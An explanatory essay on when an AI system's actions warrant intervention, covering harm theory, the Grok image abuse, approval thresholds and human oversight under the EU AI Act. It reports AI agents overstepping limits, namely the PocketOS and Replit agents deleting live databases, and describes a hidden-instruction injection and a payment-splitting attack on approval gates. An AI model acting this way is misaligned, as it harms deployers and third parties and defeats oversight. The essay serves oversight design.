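# When an AI system's actions call for intervention by its developer or a regulator

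## What oversight of an AI system's actions means

Oversight of an AI system's actions means that someone other than the system or its user watches, approves, limits or stops what the system does. An action is anything the system does that affects someone or something, such as giving an answer, making a decision about a person or sending a command to another computer. Nearly all such actions concern only the user who asked for them. A few call for the company behind the system or a public authority to step in, and it is difficult to tell which actions these are.

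Three cases show how widely an AI system's actions can vary. In the first, a hypothetical case, a chatbot gives its user a poor recipe and the cake does not rise.

The second happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small software company. It was using an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions with little human direction between them. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

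In the third case, an image tool alters a stranger's photograph to make the person appear undressed. Users of the social media platform X did this with its chatbot, Grok, in late 2025 and early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports a peak rate of thousands of times an hour.

A developer or regulator plainly should intervene over the photographs but does not need to over the cake. The deleted database is a harder case. PocketOS chose to use the agent, which suggests leaving the company to bear its own loss. But the failure also hit businesses that relied on PocketOS, as IBTimes UK noted in *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*, and those businesses had not chosen to use the agent.

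### The parties and what each can see

The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the organisation that builds an AI model or system. The deployer, such as PocketOS, uses the system in its own work or product. The definitions that accompany the EU AI Act's *Article 73* exclude people whose use is personal and non-professional from being deployers, so someone who asks for a cake recipe at home is only a user. A third party is a person affected by the system who neither runs nor uses it, such as the stranger in the photograph. A regulator is a public authority with legal power over the system or the companies behind it.

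| Party | What it can usually see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Patterns across many users, if it keeps records; little about any one setting | Change or filter the system, close accounts, make reports |
| Deployer | The setting: which data are live, who the customers are | Limit permissions, require approval, switch the system off |
| User | Their own exchange with the system | Ignore the output, complain, stop |
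| Third party | Often nothing until the effect arrives | Complain, sue, go to the police |
| Regulator | What others report and what its own investigations turn up | Demand information, fine, restrict, order withdrawal |

In real cases, these roles are split further. At PocketOS, Anthropic had developed the model, another company's product (Cursor) turned it into a coding agent, PocketOS gave it a task, and Railway, the cloud provider, held the data. According to Techzine, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by itself, using an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but carried broad permissions on Railway. A model developer would not normally know what a given token gives access to. PocketOS could have found out, and Railway could have delayed the resulting deletion.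 *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the existing gaps in information between model developers, the companies that build systems on their models, and deployers. It also argues that regulators, who monitor only intermittently, lack the tools to oversee agents and intervene when necessary.

A regulator that depends on companies' own reports may not learn that a system needs watching. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports under that law assessed Grok.

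### The possible responses

From mildest to strongest, the responses are roughly these:

1. Logging. The developer or deployer records the action and lets it go ahead.
2. Approval before the action. The system waits until a person agrees.
3. Blocking. The system refuses the request, or another system stops the command.
4. Closing an account. The developer ends one user's access.
5. Telling the police. The developer passes on what a user has said or done.
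6. Reporting to a regulator. The developer or deployer discloses a failure of the system itself.
7. Restricting a use. A legislature or regulator forbids one use and leaves the rest alone.
8. Ordering withdrawal. A regulator takes the whole system off the market.

The order is only rough. A police report is far more serious for the user concerned than a new restriction on the product, although the restriction affects many more people.

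Grok drew several of these responses within a month. On 14 January 2026, X announced that it would block the chatbot from undressing images of real people, as Kapoor reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). But on 26 January CBS News found that the tool still did so, both in the separate Grok app and for verified X users in Britain, the United States and the EU. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, which comes close to withdrawal, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026). The EU opened its own investigation on the day of the CBS test, as Chan reported in *EU investigates Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The use itself was not restricted until 2 December, when an EU-wide prohibition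 took effect, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

### Harm to others

The usual starting point for deciding when anyone may interfere is the principle John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that society may use power over a competent adult, against that person's will, only to prevent harm to others. Under this principle, the person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to compel them.

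Blocking a chatbot's answer interferes with the liberty of the person who asked for it, not that of the AI system. Mill viewed laws against selling alcohol in the same way. He granted that selling is a social act, but objected that these laws infringed the buyer's liberty.

Mill argued that society should not interfere with conduct that affects only the person who engages in it, or that affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". This is why harm to a user is treated differently from harm to a third party. The woman in the photograph had not consented to anything. By contrast, in an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and the machine lost money, but the loss fell on the company that had chosen to run the trial.

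Mill's condition that consent be "undeceived" matters a good deal for chatbots. A cook who tries a chatbot's odd recipe accepts the risk of a bad cake, but not the risk of eating a poisonous mushroom that the recipe calls by the name of an edible one, so the developer cannot use Mill's principle to justify leaving that recipe alone. Mill also exempted children from the principle, because others must protect them against their own actions. A developer often cannot tell whether a user is a child, so it cannot simply presume consent.

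Some people who accept a form of the principle draw the line in a different place from Mill. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought Mill was too hostile to paternalism, because many things can make an apparently free choice less significant than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* lists Hart and Joseph Raz as accepting that harm to oneself can sometimes justify coercion. On their view, a developer could have grounds to refuse a user who knowingly asks for help with something that would injure only that user. On Mill's view, the developer could warn the user, but a regulator could not force the developer to refuse.

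### Setbacks to interests

Mill never defined harm. Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher who built Mill's principle into a theory of criminal law, defined a harm as a setback to someone's interests that results from another's wrongful act or omission. Both the setback and the wrong are necessary. A shopkeeper whose rival sells a better product may lose everything, but the rival has done no wrong, so the loss is not a harm in Feinberg's sense. The same would be true for a translator who loses clients to a chatbot that translates well.

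The wrongfulness condition fits AI systems awkwardly. Feinberg held that natural events and bad luck can defeat an interest but that only human beings can invade one, and an AI agent is neither a natural event nor a human being. The PocketOS deletion would count only if some person's wrongful act or omission lay behind it, perhaps in handling the token or in designing the agent or the cloud service. Establishing this makes sense before punishing anyone, but it is a poor condition for an emergency stop, because a cloud company has good reason to halt a runaway deletion before anyone knows whose fault it is.

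The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records a second objection, that "interests" is hardly clearer than "harm". Suppose the woman in the photograph never learns that the altered picture exists. If her interests consist in pleasant experience, the picture has not set them back. If they consist in getting what she wants, it has, since she presumably wanted no such picture. It has also set them back if some things, including loss of dignity, are bad for people whatever they feel or want. Most people would say that she has been wronged even if she never finds out, which counts against the account based on pleasant experience. Formal definitions of harm and legal tests of significant effects are both attempts to make the notion more exact.

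### Scale

Some effects are too small to justify intervention individually but add up to a total that shouldn't be ignored. Suppose a chatbot gives out ten million recipes a week, and one in a million makes the cook ill. That is ten people a week, or about 520 a year. Each of them knows only about their own illness. Only the developer can see the pattern, and only if it keeps records and someone reads complaints.

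Mill is less helpful here, but still relevant. He thought society should tolerate "contingent" injuries, where the conduct breaches no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person. But he also held that conduct posing a definite risk of damage to the public falls outside the province of liberty. A failure with a known rate across a known number of users seems to pose such a risk, even though nobody can say in advance whom it will harm.

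Scale also matters because some actors are large enough to do great damage through a single decision. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok in the last quarter of 2025, and internal documents suggesting that its safety team had two or three people for most of that year. Even a team of three would have had about 28 million users per person. She also cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that Grok generated, which is harm on a scale that a hobbyist with the same weak safeguards and forty users could not have caused.

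### Reasons not to intervene

Every response has drawbacks. An agent that waits for a person at each step saves that person little time, and a filter that refuses questions about dangerous chemistry will also refuse some homework questions. Feinberg accounted for such drawbacks in his principle that preventing harm to others is a good reason for a criminal prohibition if the prohibition would work and probably no other means would work as well with no greater loss to other values.

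Oversight also intrudes on users' privacy, since a developer that wants to find the dangerous conversation has to look through harmless ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a remark about *Bowers v. Hardwick*, an American case about sex in a private home. According to the remark, the question was what the State of Georgia was doing in Hardwick's bedroom, not what Hardwick was doing there. The remark applies fairly well to developers reading chatbot conversations, because many people now tell chatbots things that they would tell few human beings.

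Mill opposed paternalism partly on principle and partly because he expected it to go wrong. When the public interferes with purely personal conduct, he wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". He did not apply this argument to duties to others, on which he thought majority opinion was more often right.

Intervention can also backfire. Prohibition may push a trade towards suppliers willing to break the law, as has happened with drugs, and some Grok users have no doubt moved to obscure undressing apps. But the argument seems weaker here than for drugs, because much of the damage came from moving the abuse out of obscure parts of the internet and into public replies on a mainstream platform. Together, these objections are strong when only a consenting adult user is at risk, but much weaker when the person at risk is a stranger who never consented.

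### Criteria, thresholds and triggers

A duty engineer needs more than a sound principle to decide what to do. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which settles what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which people can follow with the knowledge they have. Oversight needs a similar distinction between a criterion, a threshold and a trigger. A criterion is the feature that matters, such as harm to a third party. A threshold is the level of harm, effect, scale or danger at which a response becomes due. A trigger is an observable fact that shows something has crossed the threshold.

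In the PocketOS case, the criterion might be that an agent must not destroy data other people depend on. The threshold might be any deletion of live data that has no separate backup. The trigger would then be a delete command targeting the live database, and the cloud provider could automatically check for such a command before running it.

PocketOS had rules of a different kind. Crane, quoted in Futurism, said the company had put "explicit safety rules" in its project configuration. Such rules are instructions that the model itself has to apply. Fortune (2025) reported a similar case from July 2025, in which an agent made by Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes. Both stories rest largely on the customers' own accounts, but they suggest that a trigger should be placed where the agent cannot bypass it.

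Operationalising a criterion means turning it into something that a named person can check with the data they have. The EU's new ban shows how hard that can be. It covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person made without their consent. The European Audiovisual Observatory and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) both reproduce the wording, which requires consent to be "freely given", specific and informed, among other things. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The criterion is clear and the threshold is low, but a developer cannot see in a photograph whether its subject agreed. It has to check something else, such as whether a request would put a real person in revealing clothes. The version that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 gave developers a second thing to check. *EU bodies agree ban on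 'nudification' apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) explains that it also covered placing a system on the market without reasonable safety measures.

### False alarms and misses

Any stand-in of this sort will make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a response to a case that did not warrant one, such as blocking a swimwear company's edit of a picture when the person in it had agreed to the edit. A miss is a failure to respond when a response was warranted. The edits that CBS News obtained after X's announcement were misses, and X's own risk assessment was a miss on a larger scale. Vergnolle found that it had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

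Invented figures show how a filter's misses trade off against its false alarms. An image tool receives a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them ask it to undress someone in a photograph without that person's consent. A filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000. It misses 50 abusive requests and raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its flags are right. A setting that flags less readily might catch 80% and wrongly flag 0.1%. False alarms would drop to 999 and nearly half the flags would be right, but 200 abusive requests a day would get through instead of 50.

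The better setting depends on what happens after a flag. If the tool merely declines to make the picture, 9,990 false alarms are a nuisance and the first setting is probably right. If each flag sent a name to the police, even the second setting would report about a thousand innocent people a day. Complaints are a bad guide to the choice because users notice when a filter blocks them, while the person in the photograph may not know about the request.

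## Which actions need approval before they are taken

Each request for approval takes a person's time, even when it turns out to be unnecessary. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, reports that an agent working on a large task may make hundreds of requests in one session. Developers and deployers therefore sort an agent's actions into those that run freely, those that another program checks first, and those that wait for a person's approval.

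### How developers sort actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of the company's coding agent that sorts actions this way. The agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can inspect and undo the edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. Most other actions, such as web requests and operating system commands, go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A person steps in only after a block, if the agent asks for approval or the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in the session.

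*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes involving the owner sooner. Some kinds of action would always need the owner's fresh approval, however safe they look.

| Group | Surapani's tiers | Claude Code's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Runs freely | Low-risk reads, with a log entry | Reading, searching, edits inside the project |
| Checked automatically | Medium-risk operations, such as an ordinary change to a record | Nearly everything else, including deletions |
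| Waits for a person | Payments, deletions, changes of permissions, messages to outsiders, software releases | Blocked actions that the agent asks about, or the whole session after repeated blocks |

The order in which a system applies its rules also affects which actions need approval. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an "approval gate" that first blocks any action covered by a "deny" rule, then allows any covered by an "allow" rule, and sends the rest to a person. An action covered by both kinds of rule is therefore blocked, and an action nobody foresaw goes to a person instead of running by default.

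### What makes an action worth asking about

The international consensus on AI safety drawn up in Singapore in 2026 lists human oversight among its ten principles for managing agents. Because nobody can approve every action in a long chain, it calls for human decisions at defined points, which developers and deployers should choose by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Other work repeatedly includes two further criteria, uncertainty about what the user wants and effects on outsiders.

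The size of an action is a poor guide to whether it needs approval unless we also consider whether it can be undone. If an agent reformats 10,000 files under version control, the user can reverse the change in a minute, so a review the next day is good enough. But nobody can undo sending a confidential file to the wrong address, and a review the next day would only provide a record of it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that approval requests show whether the user could recover from the action.

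Sorting actions by sensitivity catches cases that sorting them by type would miss. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives the example of reading a bank record. Most schemes would allow this without approval because it is only a read, but it exposes financial data.

A person has the clearest advantage over an automatic check when the user's wishes are uncertain, since the user knows what they meant. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting branches (separate lines of work on the code) from the remote server. The user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. The classifier is weaker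 here than elsewhere, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than the user intended. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user said as consent.

A deployer cannot weigh effects on outsiders it has not thought of. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons as the provider's basic task. Such an inventory should reveal problems like the one behind the PocketOS deletion, which depended on a token whose permissions were much broader than its purpose.

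### A rule for when to ask

These criteria can pull in different directions, so it helps to put most of them into one calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss that nobody can undo if it is, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the reviewer misses the error with probability 1 − *d*, so the expected cost is *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) + *c*. Asking is the cheaper course when

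*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

In an example with invented figures, a reviewer catches 80% of errors and asking for approval costs $2. An agent is about to delete a database. The chance that this is a mistake is 0.001 and the loss would be $500,000, so asking is worth 0.001 × $500,000 × 0.8 = $400, and the agent should ask. The same agent then wants to send a routine email. A mistake is twenty times as likely, at 0.02, but the loss would be only $20. Asking is worth 0.02 × $20 × 0.8 = $0.32, which is less than the $2 it costs, so the agent should send the email without asking.

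The $2 figure is plausible. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured median decision times of 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much information the request contained. At $100 an hour, that time costs $0.45 to $1.07, which leaves a dollar or so for the cost of the interruption.

Making an action reversible lowers *L*. Suppose the database has a separate backup that someone can restore in a few hours, so that a mistaken deletion costs $1,000 instead of $500,000. Requesting approval is then worth only $0.80, and the agent can go ahead without it. A deployer who finds approvals burdensome can often remove the need for them by making the actions reversible, which also gives protection that doesn't weaken as reviewers tire.

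### How many errors reviewers catch

The assumption that a reviewer catches 80% of errors is generous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 97% of individual permission requests are approved. That rate alone is weak evidence, because most requests are harmless. But the company also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, with one request in each session showing a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

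This is approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making its automatic check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own data. Reviewers did better in other experiments. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who approved actions one by one stopped about 60% of the seven. Hossain and colleagues' 80 volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe actions when shown an ordinary request and 76% when shown a summary of the consequences. But these participants made only 12 or 18 decisions each, and judging requests was their whole task, so a developer who has already answered fifty requests in an afternoon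 of work probably behaves more like Anthropic's testers.

At a catch rate of 5%, the request to delete the database is still worth $25, well above its $2 cost, so the agent should still ask. But the approval offers very little protection, because it reduces the expected loss only from $500 to $475. For medium-sized risks, a low catch rate can make a request worth less than it costs. If an action has a 1% chance of being wrong and a loss of $500, the request is worth $4 at a catch rate of 80% but only $0.68 at 13.6%. Such requests also add to the fatigue. If removing them raised the catch rate for the deletion from 5% to 17%, the deletion request would be worth $85 instead of $25. However, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated fatigue under different policies and found that cutting requests helps only if the important ones remain.

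Some users stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

One remedy is to let users set rules in advance. Yan tested this too, by having one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They saw an average of 10.9 requests, compared with 18 for people asked to approve every action, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went through, compared with about 40% in the other group. Yan compared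 whole designs, so it isn't clear which feature made the difference.

Automatic checks look much better in Anthropic's data. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, so having a tired person review the commands it lets through would add little. For the database, the classifier would cut the chance of an undetected mistake from 0.001 to about 0.00011. Asking that person for approval would then be worth $2.84, barely more than the $2 it costs.

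This favours auto mode over Surapani and colleagues' tiers for ordinary deletions. I would not use auto mode for the half-million-dollar database, where the classifier still leaves an expected loss of about $55 each time. Anthropic itself advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. Someone who gets one such request a month may also read it far more carefully than a tester who has just clicked through fifty.

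### Harmless steps that add up

The rule is applied to one action at a time, so it can miss a large loss spread over many small actions. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments of $90 because of a single mistaken instruction, and the chance of such a mistake is 2%. A request for approval of each payment is worth 0.02 × $90 × 0.8 = $1.44, which is below the $2 threshold, so all 100 payments go through. One request covering the full $9,000 would have been worth $144. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested an attack that exploits this gap by having the agent split a payment into small pieces. The attack succeeded every time when there was no limit on the total and never when there was one.

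Information is harder to add up than money, as an example from Hossain and colleagues shows. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem, which is where the file's contents came from.

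Hossain and colleagues tried four versions of the approval request on cases like this and on simpler ones:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
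| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the statement of consequences could be chance, and it disappeared when the violation depended on a link across several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with either of the last two versions. A program that traces where each file's contents came from may do better. The one in this study detected 89% of 120 violations and, when allowed to block actions, cut the share of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. But it is a research system. Surapani and colleagues examined ten families of access controls and found that none fully limits what an agent can accumulate over a whole task.

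Another option is to ask the user to approve the plan before the agent starts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users no doubt reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are evidently reading them.

### Losses that fall on other people

If the user sets the rule, *L* will usually be the user's own loss. Suppose the routine email contains a customer's medical details and the agent may send it to the wrong person. The user would lose $20 worth of time and embarrassment, and the customer, say, $2,000. The request for approval is worth $0.32 if *L* includes only the user's loss. If *L* also includes the customer's loss, the request is worth about $32 and the agent should ask.

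Even when an agent asks for approval, it asks the user, who cannot give Mill's free and undeceived consent on a stranger's behalf. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that affected people need their own ways to be notified, to object and to obtain a remedy, because they bear consequences without having delegated anything. But an agent can rarely consult strangers before it acts, so someone else has to take their possible losses into account beforehand.

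The deployer and the developer are the natural candidates to set minimum rules that apply whatever the user prefers. Auto mode partly does this. Its default rules block changes to shared resources and to jobs that the agent did not create, and its classifier should never approve sending secrets or code to an outside destination. However, a user can leave auto mode and run a blocked command anyway. A minimum rule that protects outsiders therefore needs to be enforced where the user cannot switch it off, for example by the company that holds the data.

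### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 applies only to those the Act classifies as high-risk. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk in Nannini and colleagues' list of common uses, while a coding agent like the one at PocketOS generally is not. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

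- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

None of this requires a person to approve each action. Deployers have even lighter duties. They must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and must suspend the system when certain risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that deployers need not implement the oversight measures the provider specifies. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

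Reversing an output works well when the output is a recommendation. A recruiter who finds that an agent has wrongly rejected an applicant can put the applicant back on the list. But if an agent deletes a database that has no backup, there is no safe state to return to, so Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that rollback can deal with irreversible actions. A stop button doesn't solve the problem either. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and volunteers in a study by Hossain and colleagues needed a median of 16 seconds to judge even the shortest request.

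Effective oversight of an irreversible action has to come before the action, through approval or an automatic block. Later review can improve the next decision and help establish who was at fault, but it cannot protect data the agent has already deleted. Article 14 does not mention approval of individual actions, but a provider of a high-risk agent that can take irreversible actions would find it hard to comply without a control of this kind. Surapani and colleagues argue that an initial consent screen does not meet the requirement, because people must be able to intervene while the agent is working.

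### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

Requiring approval at every step would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. Answering two hundred requests at 33 seconds each takes nearly two hours. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a user who must approve every file change and command cannot start a large task and walk away. This objection is much weaker when approval is required only for the few actions that pass the test above.

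A common proposal is to require approval often at first and less often as the agent proves reliable. Under the Singapore principle, an agent earns greater autonomy through its performance. Zhu and Cai would also require evidence that people can detect the agent's failures and recover from them. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) offers a model that sets how often to check based on the agent's accuracy. In its user study, checks during a task saved time compared with a single check at the end, mostly when the agent had gone wrong early.

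Reliability lowers *p* but doesn't change *L*, so the proposal is sensible for medium-sized risks and nearly useless for the largest. With a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, the action with a possible loss of $500 stops being worth asking about once the chance of a mistake falls below 0.5%. As a rule of thumb, *n* actions without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*, so 600 error-free actions would be enough. For the $500,000 database, the chance of a mistake would have to fall below 1 in 200,000, and showing that would take 600,000 error-free deletions, which no deployer is going to collect.

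The record also has to consist of outcomes, not the approvals that the system already logs. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. If reviewers catch one dangerous command in seven, a thousand approvals in a row are weak evidence that the agent made no mistakes. The count should restart when the model version changes or the agent moves from test data to live data, because nobody has yet measured the error rate under the new conditions.

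## Measuring harm and setting a severity threshold

The rule for requesting approval requires a figure for *L*, the loss that an action could cause. An accountant can calculate the loss from a deleted database. It is much harder to measure how badly a missed diagnosis or a humiliating picture harms someone, or how much of the damage an AI system caused. A developer or regulator has to determine both before rating the harm's severity and deciding whether it is severe enough to intervene.

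### Worse off than otherwise

Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to interests, which leaves open what to measure the setback from. The usual baseline is what would otherwise have happened. On this view, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. A navigation app that sends a driver into a traffic jam has not harmed her if every other road was just as slow.

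The comparative account gives odd results when a second threat would have caused the same harm without the first, a problem philosophers call pre-emption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that targets a rebel camp but instead bombs the refugee camp beside it. The rebels were about to kill the same refugees. Because the refugees would have died either way, the comparative account implies that the bombing did not harm them, which is hard to believe.

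Harm is also hard to measure because it depends on what the outcome is compared with. A diner who leaves no tip seems to harm the waiter in the United States, where waiters nearly always receive one, but merely fails to benefit the waiter in a place where nobody expects a tip. A chatbot that declines to draft a tenant's letter leaves the tenant worse off than if it had helped, but few people would call that a harm unless the tenant had paid for a letter-drafting service.

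### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula. It needs a default action, which is whatever the assessor chooses to compare with, such as a placebo or the standard treatment. It also needs a utility *U*, a number for how well off the person is. Once the outcome is known, the harm is

the average of max(0, *U* under the default − *U* in fact).

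Nobody can be sure what would have happened under the default, so the formula averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability given everything known about the case. The "max" replaces negative values with zero, so one patient's recovery cannot cancel another patient's death. To find the expected harm before acting, the assessor also averages over the action's possible outcomes.

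Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

| Of 1,000 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | – | 300 | 400 |
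| Die, but would have lived untreated | – | 0 | 100 |

The last figure assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would and would not have recovered untreated, so it kills 20% of the 500 who would have recovered. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. Both treatments save a net 300 lives, so their survival rates are the same. Yet according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

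Treatment 2 would harm nobody if the allergy affected only patients who would have died anyway, and would harm 200 in every 1,000 if it affected only those who would have recovered. Survival would be 80% in either case, so a larger trial would not reveal the difference. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to know something about how the treatment works and which patients it kills.

### Systems judged on averages

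Developers usually report an AI system's performance as an average, which can hide cases where the system does worse than people would have. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do but sometimes overlooks an operable tumour. Suppose, with invented figures, that among 1,000 patients with such tumours, radiologists would miss 100 and the system would miss 80, including 20 that the radiologists would also miss. The system would then find 80 tumours that the radiologists would have missed, but miss 60 that they would have found.

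The system is an improvement on average, and by that measure it calls for no intervention. But if one of those 60 patients dies, the family can fairly say that a radiologist would probably have saved that patient. The hospital, comparing results across all patients rather than for one, can reply that using the system was the best policy available.

A good argument for the hospital's view is that no patient knows before treatment which group they belong to, so a patient choosing between two treatments with 80% survival has no selfish reason to prefer either. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a similar dispute in medicine. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard practice of treating whenever the average effect is positive, while Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl would also consider how many patients the treatment harms.

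Richens and colleagues add such a weight by subtracting *λ* times the expected harm from the expected utility. If *λ* is 2, one death that a treatment causes counts as much as three that it fails to prevent. Suppose an improved Treatment 2 cured 90% of patients and killed 10%. It would save 100 more people per 1,000 than Treatment 1, but with this weight the two treatments would score the same. Many people would not accept losing those 100 lives to avoid 50 deaths caused by the doctor.

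Sometimes harm can be reduced while giving up much less benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole built from trial data, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. In the brain scan example, if a radiologist and the system both read every scan and either could raise the alarm, they would miss 20 tumours instead of 80 but raise more false alarms. A hospital that looked only at the averages would not know this was possible, which is a reason to examine individual harms even when the average is good.

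Richens and colleagues also prove a more general result about objectives that score a system only on its actions and their outcomes, including human feedback on them. For any such objective, under fairly weak conditions, some change in the environment will lead the system to choose needlessly harmful actions, even if its developer retrains it in the new environment. The theorem doesn't establish that such a change is likely, but a developer cannot assume that a system that avoided harm in testing will continue to do so among different patients.

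### A rival definition

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the person ends up below the default utility
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test of causation handles pre-emption by letting the assessor hold some of the actual facts fixed. In the drone case, the rebels did not kill the refugees. If the assessor holds that fact fixed and removes the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths and harmed them. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by leaving out the bombing's effect on what the rebels did, but the assessor has to decide which effects to leave out.

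The second definition can be applied to a driverless car that comes upon a stationary vehicle and will hit it in eight seconds. The car's standard procedure gives the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than a collision would have. If Bob could expect to arrive uninjured, the car harmed him. But Beckers and colleagues distinguish this from "strict harm", which also requires that the alternative would not have been worse for him. The manufacturer considers only two options, the fence and the collision, and concludes that there was no strict harm. Bob adds a third, an alert that he says would have let him swerve clear, and concludes that there was. The definition makes clear that they disagree about which options to consider, but it doesn't determine who is right.

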